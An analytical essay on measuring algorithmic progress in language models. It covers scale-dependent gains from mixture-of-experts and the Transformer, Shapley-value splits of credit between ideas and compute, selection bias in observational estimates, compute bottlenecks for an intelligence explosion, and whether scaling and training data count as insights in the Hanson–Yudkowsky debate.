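When gains rise with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm, and more than one rate can be correct. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each using the same methods with more compute than the last. The gain of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but their gain over a "dense" Transformer (one without mixture-of-experts) stays at 2x.

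The 63 percent annual growth comes from the switch to the Transformer in 2017, which becomes more valuable each time developers add compute. The models in the series contain no new ideas. Over five years the growth compounds to more than 11x, about what six separate ideas of 1.5x each would bring, so someone who saw only the growth rate would probably infer a steady supply of new ideas.

A smooth curve of efficiency gains could come from one large insight whose value grows with compute, even though it looks like evidence for the many small insights Hanson argued for in his debate with Yudkowsky. But most of that gain would not have appeared without the growth in compute, which is closer to Hanson's picture of old methods on cheaper hardware. To find how many new ideas arrived in a period, a scorer should compare later methods with the best one in use at the start, using the same compute for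 both.

Measuring at fixed compute also lowers the estimate of total algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOPs, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade. Moore's law gives about 32 times as much compute for the same money in ten years, so a researcher with little compute may have gained more from hardware than from ideas.

### The dispute over mixture-of-experts

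The zero growth rate comes from assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant 2x gain, the figure Gundlach and colleagues took from published comparisons. Two groups that fitted scaling laws directly to mixture-of-experts models found larger gains that rise with compute.

Developers of mixture-of-experts models had usually made each expert as large as the network layer it replaced. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) split the experts into smaller ones and sent each word to more of them, which lets the router choose more precisely while the compute for each word stays nearly the same. From more than 100 trained models, they estimate that the gain over dense Transformers grows from 20x at 10^20 FLOPs to more than 40x beyond 10^25. Their largest runs used less than 10^20 FLOPs, so the 40x figure is an extrapolation across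 at least five powers of ten.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and got a lower figure. They first found good learning rates and batch sizes for mixture-of-experts and dense models at each level of compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, they predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOPs. They then trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The two ended with almost the same loss and similar average test scores, 45.5 for the mixture and 44.0 for the dense model. But the mixture scored 12 points lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 16 points higher on one programming test.

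Tian and colleagues attribute part of the gap between 7x and 20x to Krajewski's use of the same training settings at every scale, and part to a sparser design, in which a smaller share of the experts is active at a time. Their own figure deserves more weight because they tuned both kinds of model and tested the prediction in a large run.

Earlier, in 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of mixture-of-experts shrinks as models grow and that dense models would eventually overtake it. They had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so these models need more text than dense ones, and the largest were badly undertrained. When the amount of text grows along with the model, the advantage grows too. Holding the amount of training text fixed can therefore make an idea's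 value seem to shrink with scale when it actually grows.

Later studies broadly support the sparse designs. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found, as Tian and colleagues did, that larger and sparser models do better for the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that sparser models reached a lower loss at all five compute budgets it examined, though the design that needs the fewest FLOPs is not always best for a real cluster of chips. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes theoretical cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent, so the gain would stay roughly constant as compute grows.

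Some of the disagreement is about what the name covers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of adding experts may be scale-dependent, but they leave them out because their study only covers innovations through 2023. 2x is a reasonable figure for a record that ends in 2023, but 7x or more is better supported for current models.

The rise is also slow. Krajewski and colleagues' gain doubles over five powers of ten, which is about 15 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. Tian and colleagues' formula implies about 25 percent, while the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by roughly 90 percent. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the zero growth rate in the last comparison becomes 10 to 16 percent a year, still far below 63 percent. The starting level matters more to a scorer than the slope. With a threshold of 3x, mixture-of-experts fails if its gain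 is 2x and passes if it is 7x. With a threshold of 10x, it passes only on Krajewski and colleagues' figure or at compute well beyond 10^22.

### Naming a compute level

A scorer who sets a threshold also has to specify the amount of compute at which an idea must pass it. In the same set of experiments, the Transformer fails a 10x threshold at a loss of 5.3 but passes it at a loss of 4.4. The corrected recipe fails a 3x threshold at 10^21 FLOPs but passes it at 10^22.

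The right compute level depends on the question. To judge what an idea was worth to the people who found it, the scorer should use the compute they had. To explain how far AI had come by 2023, the scorer should use 2023 compute. For Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a small team pulls ahead, the scorer should use that team's compute. This counts somewhat against him, since a team with little hardware gains less from a scale-dependent insight than a large company does. If nobody specifies the level, one side can quote 7.9x and the other 352x for the same idea.

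An idea can also have little value when someone finds it and much more later. A researcher who discovered the right balance between model size and the amount of training text in 2019 would have gained little from it at 10^19 FLOPs, so a lukewarm reception would have been fair. Contemporary reactions help a scorer avoid hindsight, but they reflect an idea's value at the scale of the time and can miss most of its later value.

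Forethought argues that ideas whose value grows with compute also become easier to find. At small scale, a new method may lose to an old one that engineers have tuned for years, but with more compute its advantage can be so large that even a bad implementation wins. Forethought suggests that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a clumsy version would still beat the LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one. Good judgement about which ideas to pursue would then matter less, and one team would find it harder to keep such an idea to itself. Forethought concludes that attempts to hold back algorithmic research while compute keeps growing would probably fail, and that limiting the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress more than earlier estimates implied.

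A late discovery would also look more dramatic. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a field that had stayed with LSTMs until 2023 could have gained about 352x at once. In fact, the gain was smaller in 2017 and grew with each larger model. The insight would be the same in both cases, but a scorer who looks for sudden jumps would call it deep in the first case and might miss it in the second.

Forethought is less sure what this means for a rapid takeoff driven by better software alone. If compute stays fixed, past progress at fixed compute is the better guide, and that progress was slower than the headline figures. But each new level of compute may also make ideas useful that nobody could have noticed before, so past progress may be a poor guide to how many ideas remain to be found at far larger scales.

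All of these curves describe pre-training loss, and nobody has published a comparable curve of gain against compute for reasoning models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning probably becomes more valuable with scale, because a model has to solve some problems correctly before the training has any success to reward, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. The 10x estimate for reasoning therefore applies to the models Ho and Berg compared, and the gain may be quite different for models with much more or much less compute.

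## Dividing credit between ideas and compute

When an idea's gain grows with compute, part of the progress exists only because developers had both. Seeds and water are an extreme example. A farmer with only one of them harvests nothing, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the crop came from the water. Ideas and compute can each achieve something without more of the other, but the progress that needs both is hard to divide for the same reason.

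### One total and three shares

Suppose developers increase their compute 100-fold over some period and also adopt a new idea that multiplies effective compute by 10 at the old level of compute and by 40 at the new one. Together, the two changes multiply effective compute by 100 × 40, or 4,000, which is 3.6 in base-10 logarithms. The idea's share of that total depends on which change the scorer credits first.

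| Method | Idea | Compute | Idea's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the idea first | 10x, or 1.0 | 400x, or 2.6 | 28 percent |
| Credit compute first | 40x, or 1.6 | 100x, or 2.0 | 44 percent |
| Shapley value | 1.3 | 2.3 | 36 percent |

If the idea comes first, it multiplies effective compute by 10, and the extra hardware then raises the total to 4,000x. If the hardware comes first, it multiplies effective compute by 100, and the idea multiplies that by another 40. Both calculations are correct, but they assign credit differently for a factor of 4 (0.6 in base-10 logarithms) that appears only when developers have both the idea and the extra hardware.

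The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings. With two inputs, it splits the 0.6 evenly. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and that an input which never adds anything gets nothing. But the even split follows from those conditions rather than from anything that happened, so a scorer should report the figures for both orders alongside it.

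The ambiguity disappears if the idea's gain is the same at both levels of compute. An idea worth 10x, combined with 100x more compute, gives a total gain of 1,000x. In base-10 logarithms, the idea contributes 1.0 of 3.0, or 33 percent, in either order. Scorers can therefore ignore the order for scale-independent ideas such as AdamW, but only if they use logarithms. In ordinary units, the same laboratory goes from 1 unit of effective compute to 1,000, and the idea accounts for 9 of the extra 999 units if it comes first and 900 if it comes last.

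The Transformer's share of the credit depends heavily on whether it comes before or after the growth in compute. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the early Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 11x at 10^16 FLOPs and 352x at 2023 levels, where compute is 1.3 million times greater. Its log share of the combined gain is 12 percent if it comes first, 29 percent if it comes last, and 21 percent by the Shapley value. All three shares assume the extrapolation to 2023 is right.

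The Shapley value also depends on how a scorer divides ideas into inputs, and listing an idea's parts separately can move credit from compute to ideas. Suppose the idea in the table has two parts that are useless without each other. If the scorer enters them as separate inputs, there are six possible orders instead of two, and the parts together get 1.4 (39 percent) instead of 1.3 (36 percent).

### Swapping hardware and software for real

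Nobody can rerun the history of AI, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did something similar in another field, SAT solving, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once, and engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs. The researchers ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 one. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem on a set of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each generation solved.

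| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 73 | 93 |
| New solvers | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone adds 20 problems and new software alone adds 33, but the two together add 122, so more than half of the improvement needs both. Software gets 27 percent of the credit if we count it first, 84 percent if we count it last, and 55 percent by the Shapley value, which averages the two. Fichte and colleagues compared new software on old hardware, which solved 106 problems, with old software on new hardware, which solved 93. They concluded that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware. That is a fair reading of those two cases, but they leave out most of the improvement.

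The numbers also depend on the problems, which the researchers chose so that old solvers could solve some of them and new solvers would still find the set challenging. The new hardware helped some old solvers much more than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

### The first large estimate for language models

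*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study whose total Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain, was the first large attempt to divide the credit for language models between ideas and compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT gathered more than 400 models that they or other teams had tested on three standard collections of text. They needed each model's test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and had all four for 231 models.

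They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as model size and training text grow, and added a time trend that makes each parameter and each word of text count for a fixed percentage more every year, as if the model were larger and trained on more text. The size of this trend, fitted to the data, is their estimate of algorithmic progress. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times text, so the two improvements multiply. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

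The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, compute requirements halve every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 22,000x total for 2014 to 2023 is much less certain than this rate because errors compound. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives only about 7,400x, and the ends of the interval give about 190x and 17 million x. The 22,000x comes from a slightly faster rate, which they got by combining the ten versions that predicted best.

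Over the same period, training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of the progress and algorithms for 42 percent.

They also calculated Shapley values, but to divide up the fall in perplexity, which rises exponentially with loss and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Algorithms account for 41 percent of the improvement between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, 19 percent between the 2012 network and GPT-3, and 5 percent between a Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2. The researchers summarised such comparisons as 60 to 95 percent of the gains coming from compute and data, and 5 to 40 percent from algorithms. The range covers different pairs of models, so it isn't a margin of error around a single estimate.

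Algorithms' share of the credit for progress shrank over time. The researchers compared progress before and after 2018 and found that algorithms had, if anything, improved slightly faster in the later period, but compute had grown faster still. The falling share is therefore not evidence that insights were running out.

The method also can't show whether the algorithmic part came from a few deep insights or many small ones, because algorithmic progress in the main formula depends only on the date. Algorithms get 21 percent of the credit for the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer because two years passed. A slightly better LSTM published in 2018 with the same size and training text would have received the same credit.

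### How the choice of compute can bias the estimate

Developers adopted better methods and more compute at the same time, so the two contributions are hard to separate, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the study. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies the more specific problem that laboratories decide how much compute and text to use after seeing how good their methods are.

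If a laboratory's methods are so good that it can release the best model without training on much text, it has little reason to use more. Models trained on less text will then look surprisingly good in the data, so the fitted formula will understate what text contributes and credit too much to the passage of time. Whitfill found a sign that this had happened. In controlled experiments, where the method stays the same, the exponent that relates loss to the amount of text is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The study calculates its rate of progress by dividing the time trend by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high.

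Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a possible reduction in estimated progress of about an order of magnitude. Whitfill's factor applies to the yearly rate, which compounds, so dividing the 22,000x total by ten would not correct it. If the rate were nine times too high, the corrected total would be the ninth root of 22,000, or about 3x. That is too low, because controlled tests show a gain of 7.9x from the LSTM to the modern Transformer even at small scale. So selection bias probably explains only part of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37.

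Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the sizes of the models in its data. The bias could also run the other way. If the laboratories with the most text also have the best methods, the formula credits text with gains that came from methods, and progress looks too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year appeared as 93 percent when laboratories with better methods tended to have less text, and as 16.5 percent when they tended to have more. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

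So a scorer shouldn't simply divide the 22,000x by ten. Whitfill recommends experiments that fix the compute and vary only the method, which avoid the bias but have so far been small.

### Sending papers or chips back to 2008

The solver experiment applied to AI would compare giving researchers in 2008 modern GPUs with giving them the Transformer paper. Nobody can run it, but some calculations help estimate the result.

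BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the fastest computer in the world from 2004 to 2008. The blogger Dynomight calculates that by late 2005 it could have trained GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about 41 days running at full speed. At the 30 to 55 percent of full speed that large training runs have usually reached, it would have taken two and a half to four and a half months. A reader of the post doubted that enough text was available, since OpenAI had collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes through Reddit, which only opened in 2005.

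The papers would therefore have been valuable in 2008, at least to someone who believed them and had a supercomputer, but they would not have produced a current model. Training the largest models now takes around 10^26 FLOPs, which would have taken BlueGene/L more than 5,000 years, even after its owners doubled its speed again.

A smaller experiment suggests that newer ideas help even without more compute. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network from 1989 that recognised handwritten digits. He kept its original size but used modern training methods, and its error rate fell by 60 percent.

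The evidence on sending chips back in time is more mixed. Karpathy has said that in about 2011 he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times larger, because the field lacked ideas, and that the GPT-3 paper reversed this. Hindsight may have coloured his memory, and within about a year AlexNet showed that older methods improved greatly on faster hardware. In the discussion of the 2023 review, a defender of the papers replied that researchers with modern chips in 2008 would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, since thinking of experiments, writing the code and analysing the results take longer than waiting for training to finish.

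MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) argues that compute held the field back more than ideas did, because many essential ideas, including Shannon's statistical prediction of text, already existed by the 1960s. It estimates that training a current frontier model would cost about $105 million on today's chips, $12 billion on the best supercomputer of 2012, and $9 billion trillion on ENIAC, the American computer of 1946. But the calculation assumes that the modern training method is already known. It shows that the ideas would have been useless in 1946 without modern chips, but it can't show how far those chips would have taken people who lacked the ideas.

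In the worked example, the papers version measures the gain from the idea at the old compute, 10x, and the chips version measures the gain from the compute without the idea, 100x. Neither measures the extra factor of 4 that requires both. Comparing the two is also of little use to a scorer, because whoever sets up the thought experiment decides how many chips to send.

The result also depends on how much time the researchers have. If they must train a model immediately, the experiment compares hardware with methods. If they have ten years, those with chips will discover new methods and those with papers will raise money for hardware. Dynomight thinks that even one sentence saying that 10^21 FLOPs and a huge amount of text can produce a useful model would have led people to build one earlier. That message contains no method, and whether the choice to scale is itself an idea is a separate question.

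### Compute for finding ideas

Researchers also combine compute with their thinking when they run experiments, and this research compute affects whether and when somebody finds an idea. Training compute affects how much an idea is worth once it is known. We can learn little about one of these effects from evidence about the other.

MIT FutureTech argues that earlier researchers would have found the missing ideas sooner with more compute, because impressive results attract people and money and show which directions are promising. Its essay quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small. Their account is useful because they wrote it long before anyone knew how well large networks would work.

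Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 ideas used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced those ideas. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs on one machine with eight GPUs. Running at full speed in 2005, BlueGene/L could have done the same amount of computing in about 40 hours. FlashAttention took about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, took almost none, but its developers needed hardware equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips to test it. Nine of the 36 ideas used a negligible number of FLOPs.

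For the others, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 3.4. The compute that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the rise. Barnett also asked how many of the ideas researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half would have remained possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if the limit were eight H100 chips. He thinks this overstates the effect of the limits, since researchers would have used their compute more carefully.

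The catalogue supports the view that a small team can test a deep insight, because the Transformer, the largest gain on the list by most measurements, needed relatively little compute. But it counts only the experiments in the final papers, so it misses the compute used on failed ideas. Barnett also leaves out later tests at large scale, ideas that companies keep secret and everything after pre-training. And he gives every idea equal weight, so half of the ideas may account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

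Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether thinking can replace experiments. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back the result.

Suppose thinking and compute matter equally at first, and a laboratory's thinking increases tenfold while its compute stays the same. Its research output rises about 4.3-fold if the elasticity is 2, but only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. If thinking increases a hundredfold, output rises 30-fold at an elasticity of 2 and not quite twofold at 0.5. At 0.5, extra thinking alone can never more than double output.

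Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used much more of it per employee. If the two inputs are simply compute and staff, that pattern gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes them substitutes.

But a useful experiment may need to be nearly as large as the best current model. In a second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. Models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This gives an elasticity of -0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds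 nothing without extra experiments.

The second estimate rests on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which probably pushes the result towards zero. The first estimate has better data, but it ignores how large experiments need to be.

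Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck if it strongly complements the abilities of AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats this as possible but leaves the bottleneck out of its model.

### Choosing a division

To measure an idea's value to the world, a scorer should ask what developers would lack without it. If compute would have grown just as much anyway, the scorer should credit the idea last, at the compute developers now have, which gives 40x in the worked example. But investors may have bought the extra hardware because the idea worked. If compute would have grown only 10-fold without the idea, effective compute would have reached 10 instead of 4,000, so the idea was worth 400x.

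For a historical share, the Shapley value on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable summary if the scorer also gives the range. Here the value is 36 percent, and the range is 28 to 44 percent depending on the order. Alternatively, the scorer can follow the actual dates, crediting the idea with its gain when developers adopted it and compute with the later growth of that gain. This method is easy to explain, but when a gain rises with scale it always favours compute, and therefore Hanson.

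A forecast at fixed compute needs a different figure. If a government capped training runs at the old level, or a program tried to improve itself on the hardware it already had, the idea would give only the 10x, however large its gain became with more compute. The forecaster must also estimate how many new ideas will arrive when compute for experiments is fixed too.

Yudkowsky's scenario of a program in a basement is a forecast of this kind. If thinking can substitute for experiments, the program could make up for its lack of hardware by reasoning better. If the two are strong complements, Whitfill and Wu calculate that the program could set off an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one so much easier to find that human researchers could also set one off without increasing their effort. They consider that condition implausible.

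## Classifying scaling and better data

Dividing credit between ideas and compute assumes that a scorer can tell them apart, but two of the largest advances could be classified either way. One is the discovery that larger models trained on more text keep getting better, usually shortened to "scaling works". The other is better training data, which a scorer can treat as content or as a series of ideas about how to choose content. Reclassifying either one can change the score by tens of percentage points.

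### The case for scaling as a deep insight

Yudkowsky defined an insight as knowledge that lowers the cost of solving a whole range of problems, and few discoveries in AI have applied to a wider range than scaling. A laboratory once had to design separate systems to improve translation and question answering, but now it can train one larger model and expect both to improve.

Some people saw this early, but most of the field did not act on it. Sutton (2019), a leading reinforcement learning researcher, looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into programs, which helped for a while, until general methods that could use far more computation overtook them. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive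 search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about the game. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton wrote that the field still had not thoroughly learned this lesson. He chose his examples knowing how they had ended, but his remark about the field is good evidence because he made it more than a year before GPT-3 appeared.

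Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, training text and compute, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven powers of ten. Changing a network's width or depth mattered little by comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links their recipe for splitting compute between model size and text to the development of large models such as GPT-3. Several of the scaling-law researchers, including Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, also worked on GPT-3, so their findings probably influenced the spending on it.

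Larger companies were slower to follow. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* described OpenAI as a startup betting on an important truth that its richer rivals did not accept.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped create AlexNet, calls scaling an insight. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the big breakthrough of pre-training was "the realization that this recipe is good". He said companies loved it because spending on data and compute brought a predictable return, whereas researchers looking for something new may find nothing.

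But Sutskever's history of the field also supports the case against counting scaling as a deep insight. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, after which research would matter most again. In this account, scaling is what laboratories did when they were not looking for new ideas, and he complained that it had left the field with more companies than ideas. He has a stake in the claim, since he runs a company that is betting on research with less money than its largest rivals.

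### The case against

Scaling means using more of an input. Two laboratories that train the same model on the same text with the same compute will get the same loss, even if only one knows about scaling laws. Knowing them therefore gives a gain of 1x at fixed compute, meaning no improvement, apart from any help in dividing that compute between model size and training data. The division that Kaplan's team recommended proved wrong at large scale.

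The idea was also less new in 2020 than it looked. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported that error fell as a power law with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained models on larger and larger portions of a dataset, adjusting the model size each time, and used about 50 years of GPU time. For language models that predict whole words, the exponent was about 0.066, so ten times as much text lowered the loss by about 14 percent, and halving the loss would have taken nearly 40,000 times as much.

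Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, meaning that two to four times as much data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues thus showed that improvement was dependable but much slower than theory implied. They described the idea that more data helps as a widely held belief, and credited Michele Banko and Eric Brill with an apparent power law in language data from 2001. The literature review in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which appeared four months before Kaplan's paper, lists several more. According to *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023), attempts to predict a model's performance on larger datasets go back at least to 1993.

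The Baidu team had also made Sutskever's argument about investment. They wrote that better architectures often depend on "unreliable epiphany" and recommended larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk way to improve.

Baidu's researchers concluded that a better architecture lowers the error curve without making it steeper, but for word prediction they had compared two kinds of recurrent network. That conclusion did not hold up. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. A company that had followed Baidu's advice with the recurrent networks of 2017 would have got much less for its money than with Transformers, so part of the value of "scaling works" depends on a separate insight about what to scale.

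Hanson could also claim "scaling works", which resembles his own forecast of old methods on cheaper hardware, so it would be odd to count it against him. Sutton likewise gives the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. But he also thinks only two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit, and a supporter of Yudkowsky could call those two very deep insights.

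### A fact, a bet and a purchase

People on both sides use "scaling" for three things: the regularity in how loss falls, the decision to bet money on it, and the compute that the money buys. Only the regularity is knowledge, so only it can be an insight.

Predicting full-size results from small models can save a measurable amount of research compute. Suppose a laboratory has to choose among ten designs for a training run that uses 1,000 units of compute. If it can't make such predictions, it has to train all ten at full size, which uses 10,000 units. If it can, it uses 10 units on small tests of each design and trains only the winner, for a total of 1,100 units, a saving of about 9x. The tests must cover several sizes, because a design that loses at small scale may improve faster as it grows.

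Deciding to bet on scaling takes judgement and access to money. People can have the evidence and not make the bet. Baidu's researchers published their scaling curves in December 2017, but it was OpenAI that trained GPT-3 two and a half years later. Anyone who paid for a much larger model before those curves existed was betting with little evidence. Such a decision may deserve a great deal of credit, but it belongs under financing and management.

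The compute is an input like any other. Its value in the record is already visible as the growth in FLOPs.

### How the accounting rule moves the score

Suppose that over some period developers increase compute 100-fold, while other ideas give a 10x gain at any scale. Effective compute then grows 1,000-fold, or 3.0 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that without good evidence that scaling works, investors would have paid for only a 10-fold increase in compute. The table shows how this history scores under different rules.

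| Rule | Credit to "scaling works" | Credit to compute | Log share of all ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat scaling as spending | 1x, or 0 | 100x, or 2.0 | 33 percent |
| Split the extra compute by the Shapley method | 3.2x, or 0.5 | 32x, or 1.5 | 50 percent |
| Credit the insight with the extra compute | 10x, or 1.0 | 10x, or 1.0 | 67 percent |
| Credit the insight with all the compute | 100x, or 2.0 | 1x, or 0 | 100 percent |
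| Give full credit to both | 100x, or 2.0 | 100x, or 2.0 | 60 percent, wrongly |

The Shapley row averages the knowledge's contribution over two orders. If the knowledge comes first, it adds nothing until somebody buys chips. If the chips come first, the knowledge leads investors to pay for another factor of 10.

The last row shows an easy mistake. A scorer lists scaling among the great insights, credits it with the whole improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and then enters the growth in compute on a separate line. Multiplying the entries gives 100,000x, a hundred times the real growth. The error is hard to see in the final percentages because 3.0 out of 5.0 is a believable 60 percent. The scorer can catch the error by multiplying all the gains and comparing the product with the actual growth in effective compute.

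The rule matters just as much with real figures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 42 percent of progress between 2014 and 2023, measured on a log scale, to methods, and the rest to a million-fold growth in compute. Cheaper chips account for only about 11x of that growth if a dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, or about 23x if Moore's law held. The remaining factor of more than 40,000 came mainly from larger budgets, which Hanson's forecast about cheaper hardware did not cover. A scorer who credits all of that spending to the scaling insight raises the share of ideas from 42 percent to nearly 90 percent.

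That gives too much credit to an insight dated to 2020. Assuming a steady rate, compute had already grown 10,000-fold by then and grew another 100-fold over the next three years. Allowing for cheaper chips reduces that 100-fold to a factor of about 35 to 45. Crediting all of it to the insight puts the share for ideas at about 57 percent.

Even this figure is probably too high, because it assumes that budgets would otherwise have stopped growing in 2020. Training compute had been growing about 4-fold a year since 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a rate of 4.1-fold a year from a 2024 estimate for notable models. The trend shows no obvious jump when the insight arrived. The insight may still have kept the trend going once a single run cost millions of dollars and investors wanted more than a hunch, but the trend alone can't show whether it did.

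To estimate the share of progress that came from ideas, a scorer should count compute as compute, enter "scaling works" at 1x, and note beside it how much extra spending it may have caused. With these figures, the share is 42 percent, or at most about 57 percent if the insight is credited with the later spending. The regularity should get one entry in a count of insights, because it is knowledge and applies very widely, and that entry should be dated 2017 or earlier. It matters little for foom, because a small team that learns that scaling works still has to pay for the compute, and after GPT-3 every rival knew it too.

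### Data as content or as an idea

Hanson gave much of the credit for progress to content, which includes training text. But developers improve data in ways that look more like applying ideas. They filter out bad text, have models write new text, and train small models to imitate large ones. They also pay experts to write examples.

A practical test is whether a rival could get the benefit from a short description. A rule for filtering web pages is an idea about content and passes, because another company can apply it to its own copy of the web. Ten million worked answers by doctors and mathematicians fail and count as content, because a rival who knows how to make them still has to pay for its own. This fits Hanson's remark that he would call an improvement content if it came as a million little pieces.

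Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, may be an example of a gain that came from the content of training data alone. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that it matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common-sense reasoning with roughly a tenth of the compute. Steven Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, presumably thanks to Google's scanned collection. If the books explain the result, the gain came from owning them, and no rival could have copied it from a paper. Byrnes said better-tuned settings might also explain it.

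Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, is closer to an idea. Another commenter on the same post argued that it should count as an algorithm, since a better algorithm produces better data. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely from games it played against itself. The commenter added that practice problems for reasoning models would have been useless before somebody invented the training method that uses them. Credit is hard to divide between the data and the method, as it is between ideas and compute, because neither achieves much without the other.

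Distillation adds a third ingredient, the compute spent on the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of a Google language model called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's ability and took only 3 percent of the compute to train, an apparent gain of about 33x. But counting the compute used to train BERT, the first copy takes 103 percent of BERT's compute, so it saves nothing. If ten developers each make a copy with similar compute, the average is 13 percent per copy and the gain is about 8x. A scorer should therefore say how many models share the larger model's training compute.

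Expert-written data is the clearest case of content. Companies now pay people with doctorates to write questions, answers and reasoning. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares this to earlier expert systems, whose builders coded specialists' knowledge by hand. Hanson was wrong about the hand-built database Cyc. But the money now going to data firms suggests he was at least partly right about the value of knowledge that people collect piece by piece, although a neural network has to learn from it.

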